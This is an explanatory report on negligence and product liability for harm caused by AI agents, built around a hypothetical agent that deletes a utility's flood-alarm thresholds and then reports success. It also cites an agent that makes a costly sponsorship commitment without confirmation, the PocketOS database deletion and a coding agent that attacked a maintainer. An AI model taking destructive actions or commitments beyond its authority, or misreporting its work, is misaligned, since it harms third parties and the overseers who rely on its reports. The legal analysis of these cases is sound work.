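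In the careful version, the utility chose and supervised the agent well, so it would pay only if its duty to keep the flood alarms working was non-delegable. Section 428 might apply if the utility has a public franchise, but a court would first have to find that running pumping stations involves the kind of risk the section requires. If the duty was delegable and a human contractor had made the mistake, the contractor would pay, probably through insurance. An AI agent has no money or insurance, so the neighbours would get nothing unless they had a claim against the developer.

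| Comparison | Original story: the engineer and manager were careless | Careful version: nobody at the utility was careless |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Engineer and manager liable; utility vicariously liable for both | Utility owes nothing |
| Employee | As above, and utility also liable for the agent's own mistake | Utility pays |
| Independent contractor | Engineer and manager liable for careless selection or supervision; utility vicariously liable for both | Utility pays only if its duty was non-delegable |

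The developer may also be liable in every row of the table. English law can hold the utility liable on grounds similar to those in the last row. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce concluded that someone with a non-delegable duty, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, is likely to be liable if an AI causes the harm they had to prevent, even if using the AI was not negligent.

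### Ayres and Balkin: no discount for replacing a person

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that people might escape the many legal rules that depend on intent by having an AI agent do the act, because AI agents have no intentions in the human sense. The usual reason for inquiring into a defendant's actual state of mind is to protect liberty, for example so that fear of punishment does not deter people from speaking, but programs have no liberty to protect. Ayres and Balkin therefore want courts to apply objective standards to what an AI does and to hold the people who design, deploy and use it responsible.

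The agent's lack of intentions is not much of an obstacle for the flooded neighbours, because negligence is already an objective standard. The essay's principle that nobody should owe a lower duty of care for using an AI agent instead of a human one is more useful to them. Treating the agent as a tool breaks this principle in the careful version of the case, since the utility would have paid for an employee's conversion error but pays nothing for the agent's.

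The principle needs a baseline, though, because if the utility would otherwise have given the job to an outside contractor, it might have owed nothing for a human's mistake either. Ayres and Balkin also leave some doubt about whether anyone is responsible when everyone was careful. In one passage they hold people responsible for harm whenever the risks of using AI materialise, but elsewhere they tie responsibility to reasonable care. Their two worked examples, defamation and copyright, do not settle the question for a flood.

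### Yao: choosing the rule from the log

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses all three comparisons and picks between them by examining the agent's log. For the particular step that did the damage, a court would ask:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded sub-goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions?
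4. Was it high-risk, for instance irreversible or harmful to third parties, and taken without confirmation?

If a person controlled the AI step by step, it was a tool. If the agent pursued the person's goal by unauthorised means, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, and liability should usually go to the developer or deployer that left it unconstrained. If the agent pursued a new goal instead, Yao calls this a "frolic", the traditional term for when an employee abandons the job for private purposes. The user would then not be vicariously liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

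In one of Yao's examples, a user asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While the user slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao applies the contractor rule because the sponsorship was a means to the user's goal. The main issue is then whether the system gave the user a proper chance to confirm such a large commitment.

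The method gives odd results at the water utility, because the user's liability depends on why the agent deleted the thresholds, even though the engineer took the same risks either way. If the log shows that the agent deleted them because the new database had nowhere to put them, the deletion was a means of finishing the migration and the contractor rule applies. If the agent deleted them for some unrelated aim, it was on a frolic and Yao would release the user from liability. An employee's frolic protects the employer from vicarious liability, but not from a claim that the employer was careless in choosing or supervising that employee. Yao does not discuss careless selection of a contractor.

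The contractor comparison is open to question because the Restatement's test for an employee includes the right to control how the work is done, and a user who can stop, restrict or redirect an agent has that right. If only the control a user actually exercised mattered, the engineer could reduce the risk of being sued by leaving the agent unsupervised. Yao partly addresses this by accepting that users who knowingly grant blanket authority may share the fault.

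The emphasis on logs is still valuable because a log can show what the agent was permitted to do and what it asked before acting. Yao would also let courts hold missing records against whoever controlled the logging, so that a developer could not benefit from recording too little. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

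In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI can no longer argue in defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. All four parties in the example might otherwise try that argument. AB 316 added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. According to GovBuddy's *AB 316* (2025), the governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026.

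The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) described a failed attempt at this defence and gave no example of it succeeding. Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal disagreed and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02.

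The statute does not make anyone liable without fault. The neighbours would still have to prove every element of negligence, so a Californian utility could win by showing that its staff took reasonable care. Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about the AI. Senate amendments in September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on other defences and evidence, and the final text allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025).

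The engineer cannot plead that the agent acted on its own, but can plead that nobody could have predicted what it did, which may partly restore the barred argument. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that a novel or obscure chain of events should not excuse a developer. The same reasoning would apply to a user, and it seems right for the alarm database. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and anyone could foresee that a failed migration might lose alarm data and let a station flood unnoticed.

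An operator can more easily argue that harm was unforeseeable when the agent does something far removed from its task. Yao describes a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer in February 2026 after the maintainer's project rejected its code. Its operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog. The first operator this happens to may be able to call it unforeseeable, but later operators will find that harder because the incident is now public.

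### Dividing the loss between user and developer

Both the user and the developer may have contributed to the flood. In American law, the neighbours could sue the developer for negligence or under product liability, which courts have begun to apply to some AI software. The Restatement (Third) of Torts recognises three kinds of product defect: a manufacturing defect, a design that is less safe than a reasonable alternative, and inadequate instructions or warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, and the maker is liable for it even after taking all possible care.

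The neighbours could argue that a safer agent would have asked before deleting anything it could not restore. The developer has a good reply if the agent could do this but the engineer switched the feature off, though its position is much weaker if the feature was off by default and hard to find.

Herbosch points out that most AI errors come from training, so courts will usually treat them as design defects and apply a test close to negligence. A longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025), also argues for classing inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for it. This would help victims, who cannot inspect the data. But every model makes mistakes, and it would be very hard to trace one overnight deletion to a fault in the training data. There is also no agreed standard of adequacy against which to judge a developer's data.

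Herbosch's suggestion on causation is easier to apply. It would extend to AI a rule that courts use in some medical cases to compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. Suppose a working alarm would have given the crew a 40% chance of preventing $100,000 of damage to a home. The owner gets nothing under the ordinary rule, because the crew would probably have been too late, but gets $40,000 under the lost-chance rule. American courts that accept this rule have mostly confined it to medicine, so the extension would be a real change.

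Herbosch argues that users should answer for dangers they understood. This fits the original story if the developer had warned about deletions. It also encourages developers to warn about everything, and a long list of unlikely failures does little to help an engineer decide whether to use the agent for a particular job. A sensible court would give more weight to a specific warning, such as "may drop columns it cannot convert", than to a general notice that AI makes mistakes.

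If the user is also the victim, the user's carelessness reduces the compensation. The UK taskforce's example is a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. The neighbours were not careless, so their compensation is not reduced. The utility and the developer would argue about how much of it each should pay, and in some states the neighbours could collect the full amount from either. A clause in the developer's contract might leave the utility bearing most of the cost, but it could not remove the neighbours' right to claim.

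English law may divide responsibility by how independently a system works. Pinsent Masons reports the taskforce's view that the more an AI can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that the makers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. The two views are compatible if one company makes the model and another builds it into a database agent, but they are harder to apply when one company does both.

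A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes application developers and deployers as a "squeezed middle", more exposed to negligence claims than others unless their contracts shift the risk. They may have to pay claims and be unable to recover the money from the model's maker. A utility that uses a small vendor's agent should therefore check whether the vendor has enough money or insurance to pay for flood damage.

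### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that businesses place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by a defect even if they were not careless.

If the utility were in France, the neighbours could use the directive against the developer in both versions of the story. They would have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive gives them some help:

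- A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the neighbours have presented a plausible claim.
- A court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the neighbours show that the point is likely.
- The developer cannot reduce what it owes the neighbours by pointing to the utility's carelessness, although it may seek a contribution from the utility under national law.
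- Contract terms cannot exclude or limit the developer's liability to them.

They could still lose. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect an agent never to make a conversion error. That argument seems weaker in the original story, where the agent erased safety data and then reported success.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and destroyed or corrupted data that was for professional use. The utility therefore could not use the directive to recover the cost of rebuilding its thresholds, and a shop could not claim for lost sales.

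The directive also does little about careless users, because it covers only manufacturers and some others in the supply chain. National law would determine whether the engineer and the utility were at fault. A utility could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the agent outside the developer's control and then put it into service. Writing ordinary instructions for the agent probably would not count as substantial modification. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims prove fault-based claims, with a presumption of causation, but dropped it.

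Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) treats the European and British approaches as different regulatory philosophies. The EU has legislated for AI, while the UK taskforce expects judges to adapt existing law.

### The British and American projects

The taskforce published its final statement on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement is not binding, but it is likely to carry weight because English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, limit it to harm that nobody caused deliberately. Under the statement, professionals could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague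 would have used it, so an engineer cannot assume that refusing to delegate is always safe.

The American project is less advanced. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, announced in 2024, covers only bodily injury and property damage, so it includes the neighbours' flooded homes but not a purely financial loss. Its lead author, Mark Geistfeld of New York University, said there were too few cases to restate, so the institute is writing "Principles", which set out how existing law should adapt. Ballard Spahr's *Today's Podcast Episode* (2026) reports that open issues include whether AI is a product or a service and how to divide liability among model developers, deployers and end users.

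The institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page lists a meeting on 30 October 2026 for advisers and members to discuss a preliminary draft. As of early December, neither the institute's council nor its membership appears to have approved any part of the project. American courts will probably have to decide their first cases about AI agents without it.

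## How much supervision reasonable care requires

Most of the neighbours' case against the engineer is about supervision. The engineer could have reviewed the agent's work, rehearsed the migration or made the agent stop for approval. However many checks the engineer had done, a lawyer could still suggest one more. Reasonable care can't require every possible check, and American courts have a rough way of deciding how much it does require.

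### The Hand formula

The formula comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals decision about an unattended barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour. The bargee, the employee who looked after the barge, went ashore at five one afternoon and was still away at about two the next afternoon. Two men from a tug then adjusted the barge's lines badly, and it broke loose with five others. A tanker's propeller made a hole in its hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank.

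Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss for leaving her unattended. Earlier cases gave no general rule, and Hand explained that there could not be one, because the owner's duty depends on three variables:

- P, the probability that the barge will break away;
- L, the gravity of the injury if she does;
- B, the burden of adequate precautions.

Under the test in United States v. Carroll Towing, a barge owner who fails to take precautions is negligent if the burden of taking them (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving a barge unattended is more dangerous in a storm or a crowded harbour, but a bargee has to go ashore sometimes. Because barges were constantly moving in and out of the busy wartime harbour, the court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. It left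 open whether the same was true at night.

Hand treated "adequate precautions" as a package, but people usually decide on precautions one at a time. Suppose an accident has probability P₀ without a particular precaution and P₁ with it. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, falls from P₀ × L to P₁ × L. Reasonable care requires the precaution if

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

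where B is now the cost of that precaution alone. If the precaution removes the risk entirely, P₁ is zero and the result is Hand's own formula.

### Which checks the engineer owes

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose one unreviewed migration in 500 ends in a destructive error, and such an error costs the utility and the neighbours a combined $400,000 on average. The expected loss from one unreviewed migration is then $800.

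A database specialist could review the agent's changes before the control room relies on the new server. The review costs $300 in staff time and catches 90% of destructive errors, which reduces the expected loss by $720. Because that reduction exceeds the cost, the engineer has a duty to arrange the review. Over 500 migrations, the reviews would cost $150,000 and prevent $360,000 of loss on average.

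A second specialist could repeat the review for another $300 and catch half of the remaining errors. That would save only $40, so the engineer does not owe the second review. Each review should be assessed separately because the two together cost $600 and save $760, and a lawyer who treated them as a package could wrongly argue that the engineer owed both.

| Precaution | Cost | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Saving | Does the engineer owe it? |
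|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review that catches 90% of errors | $300 | $800 | $80 | $720 | Yes |
| Second review, after the 90% review | $300 | $80 | $40 | $40 | No |
| Review that catches only 30% | $300 | $800 | $560 | $240 | No |
| Rehearsal on a copy that exposes 75% | $200 | $800 | $200 | $600 | Yes |
| 90% review, after the rehearsal | $300 | $200 | $20 | $180 | No |

If the review catches only 30% of errors, it saves $240, which is less than its $300 cost, so the engineer no longer owes it. The engineer should still look for a better precaution, such as running the migration on a copy of the database and counting the thresholds afterwards. If that costs $200 and exposes 75% of errors, it is well worth doing. Once the engineer has done it, even the good review is no longer worth $300.

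So the formula does not require human review for its own sake. With these figures, a $300 review is worth its cost only if it catches more than 37.5% of errors, so the decision depends on evidence of how many errors reviewers actually catch.

How much review the engineer owes also depends on the job and the agent. If a flood would cost $4 million, the second review would save $400 and the engineer would owe it. If a better agent made a destructive error only once in 5,000 migrations, the 90% review would save $72. An engineer who set up a sensible routine for last year's agent might now be checking too much, or too little if they have since given the agent more dangerous work.

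### Where the numbers come from

Juries consider how likely the harm was, how serious it could have been and what precautions were available, but they do not normally do this arithmetic. The example still shows which facts the two sides would argue about.

The error rate is the hardest of these to establish, because a short run of successes proves little about rare errors. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if an agent has done n similar jobs without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in n, so 30 clean migrations are compatible with a rate of one in ten. The 90% review stops being worth $300 when the error rate falls below one in 1,200, and an engineer would need about 3,600 clean migrations to be reasonably confident that it has. Few utilities will ever do so many, and the developer may change the model in the meantime.

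Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, suggests pooling the evidence by requiring users to report major failures and near misses to a central database. Insurers would compile similar records from claims. Htin adds that a firm will adopt a safety measure if the measure costs less than the firm's insurance premium. The firm should instead compare the cost with how much the measure would reduce its premium, for the same reason that the engineer should consider the reviews one at a time.

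Htin also argues that the burden of checking can be impossible to define. If a hospital buys an AI tool because it detects patterns in scans that doctors can't, no doctor may be able to verify each result. Courts may then rely on hindsight and treat the accident itself as proof that someone was careless. This problem is serious for some uses of AI but smaller for the alarm database, because counting the thresholds doesn't require understanding how the agent reasoned.

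Htin warns that when people can't check the work well, the reviewer becomes a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing. Htin's example is the safety driver in a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Htin sees the distraction as a predictable result of asking someone to watch a system that usually works. The formula gives a similar reason not to treat a weak review as enough.

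Some scholars object to weighing costs against physical harm at all. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* discusses the work of Gregory Keating, who argues that tort law should require people to avert physical harm as far as they reasonably can, because avoiding harm has priority over providing benefits. On this view, the utility might owe the second review, since it could easily afford another $300. The disagreement matters less for the cheap checks that the engineer skipped.

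Complying with the formula leaves some risk. After the 90% review, one migration in 5,000 would still go badly wrong, and the neighbours would have no negligence claim against the utility. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk to outsiders. It may not be if the aim is to compensate every victim, which negligence law has never done.

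### What other people do

If nobody else reviews an agent's migrations either, that would be evidence in the engineer's favour under the ordinary standard of care, but not a complete defence.

*The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932) concerned two tugs that each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928, while towing from Virginia to New York. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts by radio twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter after receiving the morning forecast. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their masters' private radios were not working and the tugs' owner had supplied none. Only one company on the coast routinely equipped its tugs with radios.

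The court held the tugs liable anyway. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts therefore ultimately decide what reasonable care requires, and some precautions are so important that even universal practice does not excuse omitting them.

Lawyers usually cite the case for that principle, but another part of the opinion may be more relevant to AI agents. Hand found no custom about radios, because "some had them, some did not". When some people in a trade thought a device necessary, the court could say that they were right and the others too slack.

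Practice with agents is at a similar stage. Few programmers use AI on live systems yet, and there is no federal benchmark for reasonable care with AI, as Corporate Compliance Insights' *Negligence AI Can Courts Keep Up* points out. The engineer therefore can't rely on a settled custom of letting agents work unsupervised. If the neighbours found other utilities that rehearse migrations on a copy, a jury could treat this as proof that the precaution was available and affordable.

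The facts of the case suggest a narrow reading of Hand's remark, which taken literally would let the most cautious firm in a trade set the standard for everyone. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it warned a tug's crew of dangers they could learn about in no other way. A backup and a count of the thresholds are similar precautions, but having an engineer approve each of 10,000 changes by hand is not, even if one cautious utility does it.

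Hand gave custom more weight in *Carroll Towing*, suggesting that if bargees in New York Harbor customarily went ashore at night, custom should perhaps decide whether one had to be aboard then. Yet the same opinion cites an 1843 case in which a judge held a schooner liable for breaking loose with nobody aboard, although leaving ships unattended was the custom in that harbour. A long-standing custom is better evidence of reasonable care when it reflects experience of what works, whereas a custom about AI agents that formed last year may come only from the developer's default settings.

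### Errors nobody predicted

An agent may cause harm in a way that nobody expected. How much this helps a defendant depends on the stage at which the court considers foreseeability, and *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, by Cecil Abungu, a researcher on AI and law, sets out three:

- Duty: in most states, the judge considers foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed any duty to the plaintiff. If the answer is no, the case ends before a jury hears it.
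- Breach: the jury considers which risks a reasonable person would have seen at the time. Most states do not require the exact injury to have been foreseeable.
- Proximate cause: the jury considers whether the harm was of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk. A very unexpected chain of events can still defeat the claim.

To prove breach, the neighbours would not have to show that the engineer could have predicted why the agent deleted the thresholds. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may even treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

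Abungu focuses mainly on the duty stage, where states differ. Oregon's courts effectively presume that harm is foreseeable. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but let strong policy reasons override it. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, so a developer can argue that nobody could have anticipated the particular failure.

The proposal would not change Oregon's approach. In states like Iowa, only extraordinary reasons such as national security could override the duty. In states like New York, courts would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it resulted from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent the defendant developed. Juries would still decide breach and proximate cause.

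Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. Under New York's approach, the developer could argue that the mistake came from an unpredictable interaction between the agent and the hospital's data. Under Abungu's rule, this argument would not stop the case at the duty stage, but the developer could still win by showing that it designed and tested the agent carefully.

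Abungu's justification is that developers chose to build agents that are hard to understand. They could have used simpler, more transparent methods but preferred accuracy and autonomy, so they should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

There are several objections:

- Opacity may be less of a choice than Abungu suggests. Abungu accepts that the simpler methods are often less accurate or harder to scale up. If no transparent system could do the job, the developer's real choice was whether to build the agent at all. The argument then looks more like one for strict liability.
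- Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating argue, about negligence in general, that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries will not make anyone more careful, because people cannot guard against what they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that giving injured people access to a court is a worthwhile aim in itself. The proposal might also encourage developers to build more transparent systems.
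- More lawsuits could discourage useful innovation. Abungu answers that the rule covers only personal injury and that careful developers could still defend themselves. That is true, but a developer that wins at trial has still paid for the trial.
- A special rule for AI could disrupt the rest of negligence law. Abungu thinks the rule is narrow enough to avoid this and that courts have adapted before, notably during the industrial revolution.

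On balance, the proposal seems reasonable for states like New York, mainly because a judge is poorly placed to decide early in a case what a developer could have foreseen. It would not help the neighbours, though, because they suffered property damage and not personal injury. It also would not apply to a claim against the engineer, who used the agent but did not develop it.

In spring 2026 an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database. According to Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law Series overview*, the company's founder blamed "systemic failures" that had made the incident inevitable. After publicity like that, an engineer would struggle to argue that a destructive deletion was unforeseeable.

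### When a reviewer would have missed the error

Even if the engineer had a duty to review the work and didn't, the neighbours must show that a review would have prevented the harm. The law firm Hogan Lovells thinks causation may be the hardest element to prove in AI cases, partly because a model's output varies with its instructions and the developer may have updated the model since the accident.

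In *Carroll Towing*, the Second Circuit also found that the tug's men would have ignored the bargee if he had been there and complained about how they tied the lines. His absence therefore did not cause the barge to break loose, and its owner could recover in full for the collision damage. But a bargee on board would have found the leak and called for help, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

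The neighbours' lawyer would need similar evidence about what a reviewer would have done. Missing thresholds are easy to spot because they would leave gaps in the new table, but a single figure in feet instead of metres is much easier to miss. The average detection rate is therefore only a starting point, and an expert would have to say whether a competent review would have caught this error. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the court could ask the tug masters what they would have done if they had heard the forecast. One said he would certainly have taken shelter. Hand gave less weight to the other's answer because the lawyer's question had described the forecast as a "storm warning".

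The same reasoning applies to an engineer who failed to raise concerns. If the manager would have gone ahead regardless, the engineer's silence did not cause the flood, and the manager's own conduct would matter more.

When a review would miss most errors, an engineer could skip it every time and never have to pay damages, even if reasonable care requires it. Suppose a review costs $300 and catches only 30% of errors, but a flood would cost $4 million. The review would reduce the expected loss by $2,400, so the engineer clearly owes it. If the engineer skips it and a flood follows, the neighbours have to show that the review would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The review would probably have missed the error, so they would lose unless they had better evidence about this particular error.

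Uncertainty also compounds across steps. If the review had a 90% chance of catching the error and a working alarm would have given the crew a 55% chance of preventing the flood, the review had a 49.5% chance of saving the homes, and the neighbours need more than 50%. The lost-chance rule that Herbosch wants to extend to AI would help in both situations.

### Lawyers who filed invented citations

The closest decided cases concern lawyers who used AI to write court documents and did not check them. The first to attract wide attention was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief in a New York federal court that cited seven nonexistent cases. One of the invented cases listed a real judge as a panel member.

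England's High Court dealt with two such cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). It held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them, and it referred the lawyers involved to their regulators.

*Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a leading American ruling from the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerned a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The court found that the lawyer had used AI to draft much or all of the brief and had not checked it. It ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had been honest about what happened.

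The American rulings establish that ignorance of the risk no longer excuses a failure to check AI output. By February 2026 a public database listed 239 cases of AI fabrications in documents filed by lawyers in the United States, and Elrod wrote that lawyers could no longer claim to be unaware of the risk. The Fifth Circuit had also considered a special rule on AI but decided against it because lawyers already had to ensure that their filings were accurate.

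The check also has to suit the kind of error that AI makes. An extract in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, shows that the lawyer's briefs in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) cited real cases but included quotations that did not appear in those cases. Confirming that each case existed would not have exposed the problem. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the same court wrote that a lawyer must personally have "read and verified" every citation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

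The law firm Kegler Brown compares *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit case and concludes that courts agree that lawyers must verify AI-generated work but disagree on how harshly to respond when they don't. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) reports that the court in *Farris* removed the lawyer from the case and denied him payment for the appeal.

These decisions enforce a lawyer's duty of accuracy to the court and are not negligence judgments. The court can enforce that duty under its rules and its inherent power to punish abuse of its process, even if nobody suffered a loss. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit had already ruled in favour of the side that filed the faulty brief, so the fabrications in it had not caused that side to lose the appeal. The $2,500 went to the court and did not compensate anyone.

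A penalty can also require worse conduct than negligence. In a case about seven invented citations, the Tenth Circuit considered whether the lawyer had shown "intentional or reckless disregard" of duties to the court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*. The court found that a complete failure to check was reckless. A lawyer who checked carefully but missed one false quotation might not have been reckless, although a client who lost money because of it could still try to prove negligence.

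The neighbours' lawyer could cite these rulings to show that courts expect people to verify AI output before relying on it. But the duty to check everything does not transfer easily to other work. A lawyer can read every case in a brief in a few hours and will catch almost every fabrication by doing so, so the Hand formula would probably require it as well, whereas an engineer cannot usefully read 10,000 database changes. Someone also has to sign a brief before it goes to the court, which gives the lawyer an obvious point at which to check it, but an engineer who lets an agent work on a live system overnight has to build in a point for checking.

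### No judgment yet on an agent's actions

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a negligence judgment about harm that an AI agent caused while carrying out a task. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question of who is liable to consumers "wide open", and Wilk Auslander writes that courts are only beginning to answer it. In the 2024 Air Canada decision, the tribunal found the airline negligent for not taking reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but that chatbot only gave information and did not carry out a task.

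This may be partly because many of the accidents so far would make weak negligence claims. PocketOS got its data back because its cloud provider had backups that the agent had not reached. When a company's agent destroys the company's own data, any claim against the developer is likely to depend on the contract between them, and the economic loss rule may bar a negligence claim. A case like the neighbours', in which an agent's mistake damages the property of people who never agreed to its use, would be a clearer test.

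## How well human checking catches automated errors

Whether the engineer at the water utility had a duty to review the work depends partly on how many errors a reviewer would have caught. Undetected errors in automated work were a problem before AI agents. Engineers have used computers to analyse structures for decades, and two well-known failures happened after designers trusted a wrong result.

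### Hartford and Sleipner

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center, an arena in Connecticut, collapsed under snow early on 18 January 1978. Nearly 5,000 people had been inside a few hours before. The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars, measuring 300 by 360 feet. According to Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center*, the roof's engineers used a computer model to save time and an estimated $500,000.

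In the computer model of the Hartford stadium roof, every horizontal bar in the top layer was braced against bending sideways, but in the real roof the bars along the edges were not. Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse* gives the distance between braces as 4.57 metres in the software and 9.14 metres in the real roof.

An engineer with the drawings could have worked out by hand what this meant. A slender bar under compression buckles at a load of roughly

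P = π²EI / L²

where E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the bar and L is its unbraced length. Doubling L divides P by four, so an edge bar might carry only a quarter of the load that the model allowed. The engineers had also underestimated the roof's own weight by more than 20%. Penn State gives overloads of up to 852% in the worst bars.

During construction, the Hartford Civic Center roof sagged twice as much as the computer model predicted. The engineers replied that some discrepancy was normal. Martin and Delatte's *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* attributes much of the failure to overconfidence in the computer's results. Investigators disagreed about what failed first, and one blamed a faulty weld, but whatever the cause, the sag showed that something was wrong with the model. Hartford required an independent review of large private projects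 but not of its own arena.

In August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord, at a total loss of about $700 million. A wall had failed in a "tricell", a small triangular space where the base's large hollow cells met. The designers had used a finite element program, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces in each, but their approximation of the tricell was inaccurate. According to an account drawn from a report by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, the shear stresses were underestimated by 47%, so the real stresses were almost twice the calculated ones.

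Shear is the force that tends to slide one part of a wall past the next. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM* explains that because the calculated load was so low, the designers left out stirrups, the steel loops that would have helped the wall resist shear. Some of the other reinforcing bars were also too short. Making them about half a metre longer would have let the tricell withstand roughly 20 metres more water.

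Engineers could have checked this result by hand too. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise for engineers based on the accident, points out that an engineer can often predict from experience where the forces will be greatest. Basic statics gives the size of the shear. The two ends of an evenly loaded wall together carry the full force of the water, so each end carries half. This calculation would have given a figure nearly double the program's.

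Running either program again would have produced the same wrong answer, so a useful check had to start from a simple formula or a measurement of the real structure. Hartford also shows that such a check doesn't help if the people who receive the result explain it away.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. An engineer who reads an agent's report of success and doesn't look for missing thresholds makes an error of omission.

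*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
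|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. The suggestions were simulated and no patient was at risk, so the exact figures may not carry over to a clinic. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, an error rate no buyer would accept in a real product. That could mean the experiment understates the problem, because readers who had seen several bad suggestions had more reason to be suspicious than readers who see one a month.

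Wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, incorrect AI recommendations pushed participants' accuracy well below its level without AI. The paper also reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check, which weakens the case for relying on human review of the most complicated work.

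### Reviewing AI-written code

Programmers have a similar weakness. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and colleagues tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition is false. Some researchers hope that people could review a few AI-written assertions instead of all the code those assertions test. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertions were right, when half of them were wrong.

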